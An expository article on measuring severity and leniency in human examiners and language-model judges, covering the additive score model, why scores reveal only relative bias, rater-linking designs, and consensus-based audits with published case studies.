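# Estimating rater bias in expert scoring without an independent reference score

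## What it means for a judge to be severe or lenient

A judge is severe if their scores are, on average, lower than the work deserves, and lenient if they are higher. Both tendencies are forms of rater bias. The judge may be a person or a computer model, and the work may be an essay, a gymnastics routine, a grant proposal or a chatbot's answer. Psychologists and educational researchers have studied rater bias for about a century, and it is now also a concern with large language models, which grade essays and one another's answers. In most of these settings, nobody knows what score the work deserves, and the only scores available for comparison come from other judges.

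*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes a 1974 analysis of ten sittings of the British clinical test for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians. One examiner, "X", had seen 367 of the 2,269 candidates, working alongside ten colleagues. Of X's candidates, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the others. The 1974 analysis concluded that X was a "hawk", the profession's word for a harsh examiner (a mild one is a "dove").

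If candidates came to examiners more or less at random, as the analysis assumed, X's candidates were probably no weaker than the rest. X's lower pass rate is then good evidence that X applied a stricter standard than the colleagues, but not that X's standard was wrong. The pass rates fit three possibilities equally well. If about two-thirds of all candidates deserved to pass, X was severe and the colleagues were about right. If fewer than half did, X was about right and the colleagues were lenient. If the true figure was somewhere in between, X was severe and the colleagues were lenient.

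In 1974 the two examiners agreed on a joint mark, so X's figure partly reflects X's influence over colleagues. The Colleges later had both examiners watch the same encounter and mark it without conferring. Because both see the same candidate, patient and conversation, a consistent gap between their marks can come only from the examiners, but it does not show which of them has the wrong standard.

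### The additive model

The true value of an item is the score that it deserves under the scoring rules. A judge's bias is the average gap between that judge's scores and the true values. The simplest model that connects them is a sum:

score = true value + judge's bias + random error

or, for judge $j$ and item $i$, $s_{ij} = v_i + b_j + e_{ij}$. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, use this model for panels that assess research or grant proposals, and trace the method of fitting it to R. A. Fisher's work on crop trials. They assume that the errors average zero and are independent of one another. Suppose that an essay deserves 60, the judge's bias is −5 and on this occasion the judge errs by +2. The score is 57. Over many essays the random errors cancel, and the judge's scores settle at five points below the true values.

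The score is the only one of the four quantities in the sum that can be observed. Raising every true value by ten points and lowering every bias by ten would leave every score unchanged, so the scores determine the differences between judges' biases but not the zero point from which those biases are measured. It therefore helps to distinguish relative severity, which is how much harsher or milder a judge is than other judges, from absolute severity, which is how much harsher or milder the judge is than the true value warrants. If a whole panel marks five points too low, that shared bias is part of every member's absolute severity but does not affect anyone's relative severity.

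Published definitions often blur this distinction. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found four conceptions of leniency and severity. Two assumed a true level of performance, which researchers cannot observe. A third treated any shift of the average away from the middle of the scale as an error, which makes sense only if average performance is actually in the middle. The fourth referred only to a "rating level effect". Whatever the definition, researchers most often measured leniency by comparing a judge's average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This method can make a judge look lenient for accurately giving high scores to a group of mostly excellent work.

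*Adjustments for Rater Effects in Performance Assessment* (Houston, Raymond and Svec, 1991) defines a rater's effect using only observed scores, as the difference between that rater's mean and the mean of the whole panel. These effects must add up to zero, so the panel as a whole cannot be lenient. The definition is usable for relative severity, but a reader who takes it for absolute severity will conclude that the panel is right on average, which the definition assumes rather than shows.

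In the additive model a positive bias raises scores, so positive means lenient and negative means severe. Psychometric software often reverses this. Facets, the program that McManus and colleagues used, gives more severe raters higher numbers by default. Its manual page, Winsteps' *Positively-oriented facet = 1*, describes that as the convention in educational measurement and the opposite as the convention in health care. The meaning of "severe" also depends on what a high score stands for. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared language models with people as raters of hate speech, on a scale where higher means more hateful. Its statistical model subtracts severity from the score, so a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to label a comment hateful, and whom most people would call lenient.

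### Other faults that a judge can have

Judges can err in ways other than constant bias. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists four: randomness, differential severity, halo and central tendency. Any of these can occur in a judge whose average bias is zero.

Bias differs from random error. If four essays all deserve 60, a judge who gives each of them 55 is biased by five points. A judge who gives them 50, 70, 65 and 55 has no bias, because the scores average 60, but misses by more on average than the first. Adding five points corrects the first judge's scores, while no fixed adjustment can correct the second's. McManus and colleagues therefore advise against telling hawks and doves to adjust their marking, because a steady bias is easier to correct than one the examiner is trying to change. Severity appears fairly steady in their data. Among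 the 157 examiners who had each seen at least 200 candidates, estimates of severity from two separate periods correlated at 0.60.

A single score from each judge cannot separate bias from inconsistency. Faherty, Counihan and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, showed twelve doctors the same video of an average student performance. Working alone, four passed it, six called it borderline and two failed it. The two who failed it may be consistently severe, or they may have been harsh only that once. Finding out requires many items per judge, and the answer differs from one set of judges to another. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of large-scale essay marking and estimated that a tenth of essays received a score at least 5 points off on a 50-point scale,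 mostly because of inconsistency, not bias. Language models' errors can instead come mostly from bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them steadier but no more accurate, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

Differential severity is severity that changes with the kind of item. A judge who gives women five points too many and men five too few has an average bias of zero if the two groups are equally large, even though every candidate receives the wrong score. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* describes such an examiner as "hawkish" to one sex and "doveish" to the other. The word "bias" can mislead here, because Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, reserves "rater bias" for this pattern, while MacKay and colleagues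 use "bias" for the constant term in the sum.

Halo occurs when a judge gives one item several sub-scores and lets an overall impression influence them all. For example, an essay may deserve 9 for grammar, 5 for argument and 4 for style, but a judge who finds it middling gives it 6 for each. The total is still right, but the sub-scores don't show the student which skills are strong or weak. Equal sub-scores do not prove halo because, as *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* points out, they can also come from an essay that really is equally good in every respect.

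A judge with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale. For example, the judge might give scores of 35, 50 and 65 to items that deserve 20, 50 and 80. The average is correct, but the judge has been lenient to the weakest item and severe to the best. Saal and colleagues distinguish central tendency from restriction of range, in which scores bunch together anywhere on the scale. A judge who scores almost everything between 75 and 80 restricts the range without showing central tendency.

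### Comparison with other judges or with an accepted score

Measuring a judge's severity requires comparing the judge's scores with other scores. Eckes distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A norm-referenced comparison uses the scores of other judges, individually or on average. A criterion-referenced comparison uses scores accepted as correct, which usually come from a group of experts who have discussed a set of sample performances and agreed on a score for each.

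The weakness of a norm-referenced verdict is that it depends on which raters are compared. A chapter on the marking of German essays in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) gives the scores of three raters on a four-level scale. Rater 13 and rater 03 had 21 essays in common. They disagreed on 16, and rater 13 gave the lower level each time. The chapter concludes that either rater 13 was more severe or rater 03 was more lenient, which is all that these scores can establish. Rater 13 also shared 20 essays with rater 16, and the two agreed on 12. On the other eight, rater 13 gave the higher level five times and the lower level three times. Rater 13 therefore looks very severe compared with rater 03 but slightly lenient compared with rater 16.

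A criterion-referenced comparison does not shift in this way, but it is only as reliable as the criterion. The Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's study had human scores from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who had marked them. Measured against those scores, the most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. When Sunkavalli measured the models against their own average instead, their order and the 219-point spread stayed the same, and only the zero point moved. The human scores are therefore needed to claim that a model is harsher than the human standard, but not to claim that one model is harsher than another.

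### What makes a reference independent

Auditors often say that they have compared a judge with an "independent" reference score. The word can mean at least three things.

A judge may be called severe or lenient relative to a reference that leaves out that judge's own scores. If five judges score an essay, the auditor compares each one's score with the average of the other four, so that the judge's own score doesn't affect the reference. But all five may share a mistake, which this comparison would not detect.

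Calling a judge severe or lenient may mean that the judge scores lower or higher than experts outside the panel who score the same items. The auditor compares every panel member with these experts, so no score appears on both sides of the comparison. The experts may still share the panel's biases, for example if they learned the rules from the same trainer or come from a profession with the same prejudices.

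In the most demanding sense, a reference is independent only if its errors are unrelated to the panel's. Using different people does not guarantee this. *Rater accuracy and training group effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems* examined 567 raters in 110 teams who marked high-stakes examinations in England, and found that a rater's accuracy depended significantly on the team the rater had trained in. Raters who had trained under the same leader thus tended to be similarly accurate, so an auditor who checked one of them against a teammate would be using a second person but not a fully separate source of error.

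In the additive model, the average gap between a judge's scores and a reference over many items comes to the judge's bias minus the reference's bias. Suppose a training session taught everyone to deduct five points for a fault that the rules ignore. The panel and the experts who supply the reference would both have a bias of −5, so the gap would be zero and an audit would not reveal that the panel is five points too severe. Outside experts whose errors are unrelated to the panel's would not systematically share the deduction, but they could have a different bias. If they are three points too lenient, the same panel will appear to be eight points too severe. Measuring absolute severity requires a reference whose own bias is zero or known, and independence in any of the three senses does not guarantee this.

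### When severity matters

Severity does little harm to a ranking if every judge scores every item. On a panel of five, a judge with a constant bias of −10 lowers each item's average by two points, which leaves the order unchanged. But if a judge is more severe on some items than on others (differential severity), the order can change even when every judge scores every item.

When different judges score different items, people's scores depend partly on which judge they happen to get. If two essays both deserve 60, but a judge with a bias of −5 scores one and a judge with a bias of +5 scores the other, their scores will differ by ten points. The same problem can affect whole groups. A Winsteps tutorial gives the example of students in California who average 3.7 and students in New York who average 3.5, with separate raters for each group. The Californians may be better, or their raters may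 be more lenient, and nobody can tell which without some link between the two sets of ratings.

Small differences in severity can change who passes an examination. McManus and colleagues recalculated the results of 10,145 candidates to allow for the severity of the examiners each had met. The adjusted marks correlated with the original ones at 0.991, so the ranking hardly changed. Even so, 263 candidates who had failed would have passed, and 156 who had passed would have failed, together about 4% of the total. Ten examiners saw each candidate, which reduced the effect of any one examiner's severity or leniency. With a single grader, the full bias would remain in the mark. Sunkavalli found that twelve language models all correlated about equally with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest and the mildest were 219 points apart. A school that chose among them by correlation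 alone could fail far more students with one model than with another.

Comparing results across years raises the same difficulty, because the judges may change even if the work stays the same. In Sunkavalli's data, replacing the judging model with its next version was enough to make a cohort's results appear to fall by 133 points.

The kind of severity that matters depends on the decision. An examining body needs to know only the examiners' relative severity to treat candidates in the same sitting alike, and the adjustment by McManus and colleagues corrects only for that. If the pass mark is fixed, the body also needs to know their absolute severity. When every examiner marks five points too low, the ranking doesn't change, but a candidate who deserves 52 gets 47 and fails an examination with a pass mark of 50.

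## Why scores alone reveal only differences between judges

Suppose four judges, A, B, C and D, each mark the same three essays out of 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume none of them makes random errors.

| Judge | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Judge A gives every essay ten points more than judge D, and B and C are halfway between. The same twelve scores could arise in two different worlds. In World 1, the essays deserve 60, 70 and 80, so D is exactly right, B and C are five points too lenient, and A is ten points too lenient. In World 2, the essays deserve 70, 80 and 90, so A is exactly right, B and C are five points too severe, and D is ten points too severe.

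### The shift argument

Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. In the additive model, $s_{ij} = v_i + b_j + e_{ij}$, take any number $k$, add it to every true value and subtract it from every judge's bias. The score becomes

$(v_i + k) + (b_j - k) + e_{ij} = v_i + b_j + e_{ij} = s_{ij}$

so $k$ cancels from every score. World 2 is World 1 with $k = 10$. Setting $k = 5$ gives a third world, in which B and C are right, and there are infinitely many others. Averages, correlations and agreement statistics come out the same in all of them, because the scores are the same. MacKay and colleagues call this an "obvious degeneracy" in the equations. Latent-class models, which estimate judges' error rates for items that fall into categories, seem to escape it, but only with the help of further assumptions.

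Subtracting $k$ from every judge's bias leaves the differences between judges unchanged, since $(b_A - k) - (b_D - k) = b_A - b_D$. A is ten points milder than D whatever the value of $k$, so we can infer the judges' relative severity from the scores.

The ends of the scale limit $k$ only weakly. If no essay can deserve less than 0 or more than 100, then $k$, measured from World 1, lies between −60 and 20. D could still be anything from 60 points too lenient to 20 points too severe.

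Real judges make random errors, so marking more essays gives a more precise estimate of the gap between A and D, but it doesn't narrow the possible values of $k$. Adding judges doesn't either, because each new judge has an unknown bias. A fifth judge who gives the essays 62, 72 and 82 is two points too lenient in World 1 and eight points too severe in World 2, and the scores fit both worlds equally well. In the British physicians' examination, McManus and colleagues had 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners, but their model had only 1,258 free parameters for examiners' severity because the zero point has to be set by convention.

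A shared error can also vary from item to item. Suppose essay 3 is long and all four judges give long essays ten extra points. In World 1, essay 3 would deserve only 70, the same as essay 2, but the judges' scores would be unchanged. This error is worse than a constant shift because it changes the ranking. The additive model rules it out by assuming that each judge has a single bias for all items.

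Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied this problem in language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Such judges often prefer elaborate answers. Xu and colleagues prove that the comparisons cannot separate this preference from real quality, so it cannot be estimated from them and subtracted. If elaborate answers were better than assumed and the judge's preference for elaboration were correspondingly weaker, every verdict would be exactly as probable. The paper notes that this would not surprise psychometricians. In 48 sets of verdicts from real models, the best fit to the data was the same to four decimal places whatever strength of preference was assumed, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

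Showing the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version did help. The fit then depended strongly on the assumed preference. The new information was that the two versions had the same quality, which the evaluators knew because they had built the answers.

Even the size of a point can be arbitrary. If judges may stretch or compress the scale, the ten-point gaps between the three essays could be five-point gaps that all four judges double. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in ranking language models from other models' pairwise verdicts. Its predictions stay the same if every model's score doubles and every judge becomes half as sensitive to differences in quality, so it fixes the unit by setting one reference judge's sensitivity to 1.

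### Judges who share no items

Comparing two judges' severity also requires something that links their scores, such as shared essays. Suppose that A and B mark essays 1 to 3, while C and D mark essays 4 to 6, and that each judge gives the same three scores as before. A is still five points milder than B, and C is five points milder than D. But no shared essays now link A and D, so their relative severity depends on how the two sets of essays compare. If the sets are equally good, A is ten points milder than D. If the second set is ten points worse, A and D are equally severe. If it is twenty points worse, D is ten points milder than A.

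MacKay and colleagues describe the general case with a graph in which each judge and each item is a dot, and a line joins each judge to every item that judge scored. In the example, the graph has two separate clusters of five dots, one containing A, B and their three essays, and the other containing C, D and theirs. Mathematicians call such clusters connected components. MacKay and colleagues show that the number of undetermined constants equals the number of components, which is two here.

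If the true value of essay 1 rises by $k$, the biases of A and B must each fall by $k$ to keep their scores unchanged. The true values of essays 2 and 3 must then rise by $k$, because A and B marked those too. The change spreads along the lines to the whole cluster, but not to C, D or their essays, because no line leads to them. Each cluster can therefore shift up or down by its own amount. When the graph is in one piece, only the single constant of the shift argument remains undetermined.

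One extra score can link the two clusters. If B also marks essay 4 and gives it 65, as C did, then B and C are equally severe. Since A is five points milder than B, and C is five points milder than D, A is ten points milder than D. In practice, that one score would contain random error, which would affect every comparison between judges in different clusters.

Examining bodies face this problem when examiners work at separate centres. McManus and colleagues describe two centres with four examiners each, where nobody can compare standards between the centres until an examiner from one marks alongside someone at the other. They analysed parts of their data to see how much data they needed. The eighth and ninth sittings alone fell into 19 disconnected groups, but the first and ninth together were connected, as was every set of three sittings they tried. They concluded that it was not technically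 possible to adjust the results of a single sitting for examiner severity.

A design can be disconnected even when two judges mark every item. If judges always work in the same pairs, each pair forms its own component. For clinical examinations, *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* therefore recommends using at least two raters per examinee and changing the combinations of raters several times.

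Connected designs can require few ratings. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters judged four pieces of music each. Every rater shared two pieces with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, describes an even sparser plan, in which only one judge reads each essay. Each of 32 people writes three essays, which go to three different judges. The twelve judges give only 96 ratings in total, compared with 1,152 if every judge rated every essay. The writers link the judges in this plan, so it works only if a person's ability is the same in all three essays.

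A thinly connected design gives less precise estimates. In a ring of 99 judges, those on opposite sides are about 49 steps apart, and each step adds error. Under the additive model, the uncertainty in their relative severity is about five times that for neighbours. MacKay and colleagues measure a design's strength by $\mu_2$, a number calculated from the graph that is zero when the graph is disconnected. The largest effect a given change in the scores can have on the estimates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu_2}$. In their small examples, $\mu_2$ is about 0.42 for a fully connected panel and about 0.18 for a moderately connected one, so the second panel's estimates could move about one and a half times as far.

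Software may print results for disconnected groups in a single column, as if they were comparable. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for the Facets program, gives an example in which student 1 has a measure of 0.09 and student 11 a measure of −0.45. The two belong to separate groups, so the program has reported one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, and the gap of 0.54 between them is meaningless.

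If the data have already been collected and the groups share nothing, the analyst has to supply the link. One option in the manual is to assume that the people assessed in each group are equally able on average. This is reasonable if they were assigned to groups at random, and the 1974 verdict on examiner X relied on the same assumption. Random allocation can therefore replace shared items, with some loss of precision, but it doesn't help estimate the constant that all the groups have in common.

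### What the usual fixes assume

Many sets of biases fit the same scores, so a program that reports only one set needs a rule for choosing it. The table shows the biases that several such rules give for the four judges.

| Rule | Essays deserve | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases sum to zero | 65, 75, 85 | +5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| A is correct | 70, 80, 90 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| D is correct | 60, 70, 80 | +10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
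| Essay 2 deserves 78 | 68, 78, 88 | +2 | −3 | −3 | −8 |

Every row fits the scores perfectly, and A is ten points above D in all of them. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer one rule to another.

The most common rule makes the biases sum to zero, as Houston and colleagues' definition of a rater's effect does. Anyone who treats a panel's average score as an essay's true value has made the same choice, perhaps without noticing. The zero point then depends on who is on the panel. With B's scores unchanged, B's bias goes from 0 to about −1.7 if D leaves, or to about +1.7 if A leaves instead.

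MacKay and colleagues applied the rule to 11 assessors of 43 grant proposals. In the simpler version of their analysis, the estimated biases ran from −20.7 to +14.6, and one assessor's was exactly 0.0. The 35-point spread is estimated from the data, but the 0.0 doesn't show that the assessor was accurate. If the panel as a whole was 15 points too generous, that assessor was too, and the harshest one was less than six points too severe.

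The same convention is now used for language models. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, had five models grade answers to 820 problems and found that the graders' raw leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Their statistical model centres the five leniency terms on zero. They call the resulting scale "judge-neutral", but it is neutral only among these five graders. If all five were too generous by the same amount, the extra marks would lower the estimated difficulty of the problems.

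Treating one judge as correct at least makes the assumption explicit. A panel might choose its most experienced member, and may have good reasons to, but those reasons have to come from outside the scores.

Other rules fix the zero point through the items. MacKay and colleagues suggest choosing a reference value, such as the average that the panel's organisers expect, and requiring the average true value minus the average bias to equal it. For the four judges, a reference value of 65 gives World 1 and a value of 85 gives World 2. MacKay and colleagues prefer this rule because it makes the estimates less sensitive to changes in the scores, but this numerical advantage is not evidence of which world is real. The model in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* similarly assumes a normal distribution for examinees' ability and puts no constraint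 on raters' severity. Fixing the centre of that distribution also sets the zero point for the raters.

A subtler rule treats the judges as a random draw from a population whose average bias is zero. It looks more scientific than the other rules because it comes with a margin of error. The four judges' biases have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the panel's average bias would be zero, give or take 2. Worlds 1 and 2, where the average is +5 and −5, would both look unlikely. With 100 judges and the same spread, the margin would fall to 0.4. But that confidence depends entirely on the assumption that the population's average bias is zero. If the whole profession marks five points too generously, a larger panel only makes the wrong answer look more certain. MacKay and colleagues tested their method on simulated assessors whose biases came from a distribution centred on zero, so the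 assumption was true by construction.

Assumptions of this kind often enter a model as a prior, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data, or as a penalty on large estimates. Liu and colleagues warn that when several solutions fit equally well, the penalty rather than the data determines which one is chosen. The prior that Xu and colleagues examined in effect assumes that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones. Correcting for elaboration helped when this was roughly true, but it made the rankings worse once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

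Using unadjusted scores also requires an assumption. Linacre points out that it means treating a given mark as the same level of performance whoever awarded it, which assumes that all judges are equally severe. This assumption is stronger than any rule in the table, and when judges score the same items, their scores can contradict it, as A's and D's do.

Unlike the other rules, known scores for some items add information from outside the panel. The panel's scores can only partly check that information. All four judges put 20 points between essays 1 and 3, so their scores are evidence against a claim that those essays deserve 60 and 90. But their scores fit 60 and 80 as well as they fit 70 and 90, so they cannot reveal an error that shifts all the known scores by the same amount.

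## Comparing each judge with the panel's consensus

The simplest way to look for a severe or lenient judge is to compare each judge with the panel. For each item, the auditor combines the panel's scores into a consensus score and subtracts it from the judge's own score. The average of these differences across all items is the judge's consensus deviation. The consensus score can be the mean, the median (the middle score) or a trimmed mean (the mean after dropping the highest and lowest scores).

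In the running example, all three methods give the essays consensus scores of 65, 75 and 85. Judges A, B, C and D therefore deviate from the consensus by +5, 0, 0 and −5, the same figures as under the rule that biases sum to zero.

These figures describe the judges' relative severity correctly, but in World 1 every judge's bias is five points higher than the figure. The consensus includes the panel's average bias of +5, called the common bias, so subtracting the consensus from a judge's scores removes that bias.

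In the additive model, a judge's average deviation from the panel mean approaches $b_j - \bar{b}$ as the number of items grows, where $\bar{b}$ is the average bias of the panel. The method doesn't require the true values because they cancel.

### Leaving the judge out

Each judge's own score is part of the consensus, which makes the judge's deviation from it look smaller. If judge A on a panel of four gives an essay four more points, the panel's mean rises by one point, so A's deviation rises by only three. With $n$ judges, each extra point adds $(n-1)/n$ of a point to the deviation, or 80% of a point on a panel of five.

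Many auditors therefore use a leave-one-out consensus, which averages only the other judges' scores. For A on essay 1, this is the mean of 65, 65 and 60, or 63.33, so A's deviation is +6.67 instead of +5.

When every judge scores every item, this correction only changes the scale. Let $s$ be a judge's score for an item and $m$ the mean of all $n$ scores. The other judges' scores add up to $nm - s$, so the leave-one-out deviation is

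$s - \dfrac{nm - s}{n-1} = \dfrac{n}{n-1}(s - m)$

The leave-one-out deviation is the ordinary deviation multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, which is 4/3 for a panel of four. The four deviations become +6.67, 0, 0 and −6.67. The ordinary deviations and the number of judges fully determine these values, so leaving each judge out of the mean adds no information about common bias or anything else.

The ordinary deviations sum to zero, as Houston and colleagues' rater effects do, and they still sum to zero if they are all multiplied by the same number. The larger figure also isn't necessarily closer to the judge's bias. A's bias is +10 in World 1 and 0 in World 2, so +6.67 is a better estimate than +5 in World 1 but a worse one in World 2.

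### When judges score different items

The multiplier varies from item to item if the number of judges does. Leaving a judge out of the consensus doubles that judge's deviation on a panel of two but increases it by only a ninth on a panel of ten.

A more serious problem is that judges are then compared with different colleagues. Suppose B always marks with A, and C always marks with D. B scores each essay five points lower than A does, and C scores each essay five points higher than D does. B looks severe and C lenient, although they would give any essay the same score. The deviations on each essay still sum to zero, but the judges' average deviations need not, because some judges may mark more essays than others.

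Comparing judges' raw averages is also risky when they score different items. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 language models answer 420 questions and score one another's answers, but not their own. The models that wrote better answers tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). Part of this pattern would appear even if all the judges were equally severe, because leaving out a better model's own answers gives it a slightly worse set to score. This effect is small. A model whose answers are one point better would give the 11 others an average score about an eleventh of a point lower. Margalit and colleagues also fitted an additive model that compares judges on the same answers, and it moved no language model by more than one place in the ranking.

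### Medians and lenient majorities

One extreme judge can distort the panel mean and make the other judges look biased. Suppose an essay deserves 60, four judges give it 60 and a fifth gives it 80. The mean is 64, so the four accurate judges appear to be four points too severe. Comparing each judge with the mean of the others gives the lenient judge the correct deviation of +20, but moves the accurate judges from −4 to −5. The median and the trimmed mean are both 60, and give all five judges the correct deviation.

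The median gives this protection only while the lenient judges are a minority. If three lenient judges give the essay 70 and two accurate ones give it 60, the median is 70, so the lenient judges have deviations of zero and the accurate ones appear ten points too severe. The mean is 66, which at least splits the disagreement between the two groups, at +4 and −6. Deviations from a median don't have to sum to zero, and leaving each judge out of the median they are compared with no longer multiplies all the deviations by the same number. Here it raises the lenient judges' deviations to +5 but leaves the accurate judges' at −10.

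For yes-or-no verdicts, the median is the majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models whether feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5%, the most of any model, but it also rejected the most valid feedback. An auditor who compared Gemini with the majority would count both its correct and its mistaken rejections as severity.

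Jain and colleagues raised the share of invalid feedback caught to 30.9% by rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models marked it invalid. But they needed the experts' verdicts to find that four was the best threshold.

### Five language models and 26 experts

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), a study from Visa's research division, compared leave-one-out deviations with the scores of outside experts. Five language models each wrote an account of which kinds of merchant are risky for a payment network and why. The same models then scored all five texts, including their own, for accuracy, quality of reasoning, consistency, completeness and practical use. Each judge scored each text ten times, and the study used the averages. It also repeated the exercise with the writers' names hidden.

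Twenty-six professionals from a payment network scored the same texts using the same criteria, without knowing which model had written which text.

GPT-5.1 gave its own text 8.80 out of 10, which was 0.33 below the other four models' average of 9.135 but only 0.01 below the experts' average of 8.81. GPT-5.1 therefore differed from the other models mostly because they scored its text generously. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own text 0.77 above its peers' average and 1.14 above the experts' average. Grok 4 scored its own text 0.71 above its peers' average and 1.03 above the experts' average. Hiding the writers' names reduced the models' deviations on their own texts by about a quarter on average, but none changed sign.

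Over all the texts, the five models scored 0.46 points higher than the experts on average. Comparing the models only with their own consensus could not have shown this difference. The next table gives each judge's average published score for the five texts, with the names visible, and compares it with both the models' consensus and the experts' scores.

| Judge | Average score given | Minus the other four judges' average | Minus the experts' average |
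|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.60 | −0.24 | +0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.01 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
| Grok 4 | 9.00 | +0.25 | +0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.58 | −0.28 | +0.24 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.80 | 0.00 | +0.46 |

The deviations from the other judges must sum to zero, so some judges look severe and others lenient, but all five are lenient compared with the experts. Perplexity Sonar looks perfectly calibrated against the other judges but scores almost half a point higher than the experts. GPT-5.1 closely matches the experts on its own text but not on the other models' text. It scored Perplexity Sonar's text 0.69 points higher than the experts did.

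Under the procedure, each total should equal the average of its five criterion scores, but three of the 25 published totals differ from that average by 0.2 to 0.4 points. These differences cancel out across the panel, so they don't change the overall gap of 0.46. A more important limit is that the judges scored only five texts. Scoring each text ten times reduces random error but doesn't show how the judges would score other texts.

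Wang and colleagues call their leave-one-out consensus "judge-independent" and write that it "eliminates circularity". This is true in the sense that a judge's own score does not affect the reference. They prove this by showing that if a judge adds a point to a score, the deviation rises by a full point.

The reference comes from within the panel, so it is not independent in that sense. For example, GPT-5.1's and Gemini's scores each help set the reference for the other. Leaving a judge out also doesn't make the judges' errors unrelated. If the experts are right, all five models tend to score too high, so removing one leaves four with the same tendency.

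Shared preferences can have the same effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. When judging whether the language was acceptable, the models agreed with one another about as much as the people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.207. Averaging more models brought the result closer to what the models had in common, not to the human scores.

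Wang and colleagues present the fact that the judges' deviations sum to zero as a strength. They point out that if all the judges give the same score, every deviation is zero, even if that score is too high. That property suits a measure of relative severity but not absolute severity.

The 26 experts provide a reference from outside the panel, but they may be biased themselves. They came from one payment network, and if they scored 0.46 points too low, the models were right on average. The study also compared the models' risk assessments with four years of payment data and found correlations between 0.49 and 0.77. These correlations indicate how well the models identify risky merchants, but they don't show how many points the models' explanations deserve, so they can't establish whether the models or the experts had the right standard.

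### What consensus is good for

An organisation can calculate consensus deviation as soon as a panel has finished, without extra judges or scores. It can quickly reveal a judge who uses the scale differently from the others. *PersonaArena* (2026), which evaluates role-playing by language models, includes a small trial in which six judges scored four models on three role-plays each. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave an average score of 4.49, compared with 4.01 for the whole panel. These twelve role-plays were enough to justify a closer look at DeepSeek-R1, but not to show whether its standard was better than that of the other judges.

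A consensus is also less noisy than a single colleague's score. If judges' random errors are unrelated, the average of four colleagues' scores has half the random error of one score. A deviation from the consensus that persists over many items is then good evidence of a real difference in severity.

The consensus can also rank work well, even if its scores are too high or too low overall. Margalit and colleagues tested their 12 models on questions with known answers. The scores models received from their peers correlated with their accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, the models' scores for their own answers correlated at only 0.538. These results support using peers to decide which model is better. They can't reveal leniency shared by all the judges, because adding a point to every score leaves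 a correlation unchanged.

The results were weaker for individual answers to the models' own questions, where the peer scores correlated with one human assessor's ratings at 0.520. Margalit and colleagues therefore describe their ranking as "cohort-relative" and warn that the models may share blind spots.

### Judges who move towards the consensus

Monitoring judges by their consensus deviation can change how they score. If an organisation reappoints judges who stay close to the panel, a judge has a reason to predict colleagues' scores instead of giving the score the work deserves. In World 1, D is exactly right but has a deviation of −5. If the other judges don't change, D can improve this record only by becoming too lenient.

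Suppose that A and D each move halfway towards the panel's average. Their deviations shrink to +2.5 and −2.5, but the panel's common bias is still +5. If they move all the way, every deviation is zero, and the audit detects no bias even though every judge is five points too lenient.

In some sports, judges learn their colleagues' scores for one performance before rating the next. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) describe this system, called open feedback, in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*. To test its effect in gymnastics, researchers later randomly divided 23 certified Flemish judges into panels of up to five, which rated 30 videotaped vaults in two sets of 15. In the first set, scores varied less within the panels that received feedback. This conformity continued in the second set even when the feedback stopped.

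Because it continued, the researchers concluded that the judges had used one another's scores as information about the right answer, and had not simply been afraid to stand out. The experiment varied what judges could see, not how they were assessed, so it does not measure the effect of rewarding closeness to the consensus. But an organisation that tells judges their deviations gives them similar information and a reason to act on it. The smaller spread also doesn't show whether the scores became more accurate. Control scores from experts outside the panel, which gymnastics also uses, help to check this.

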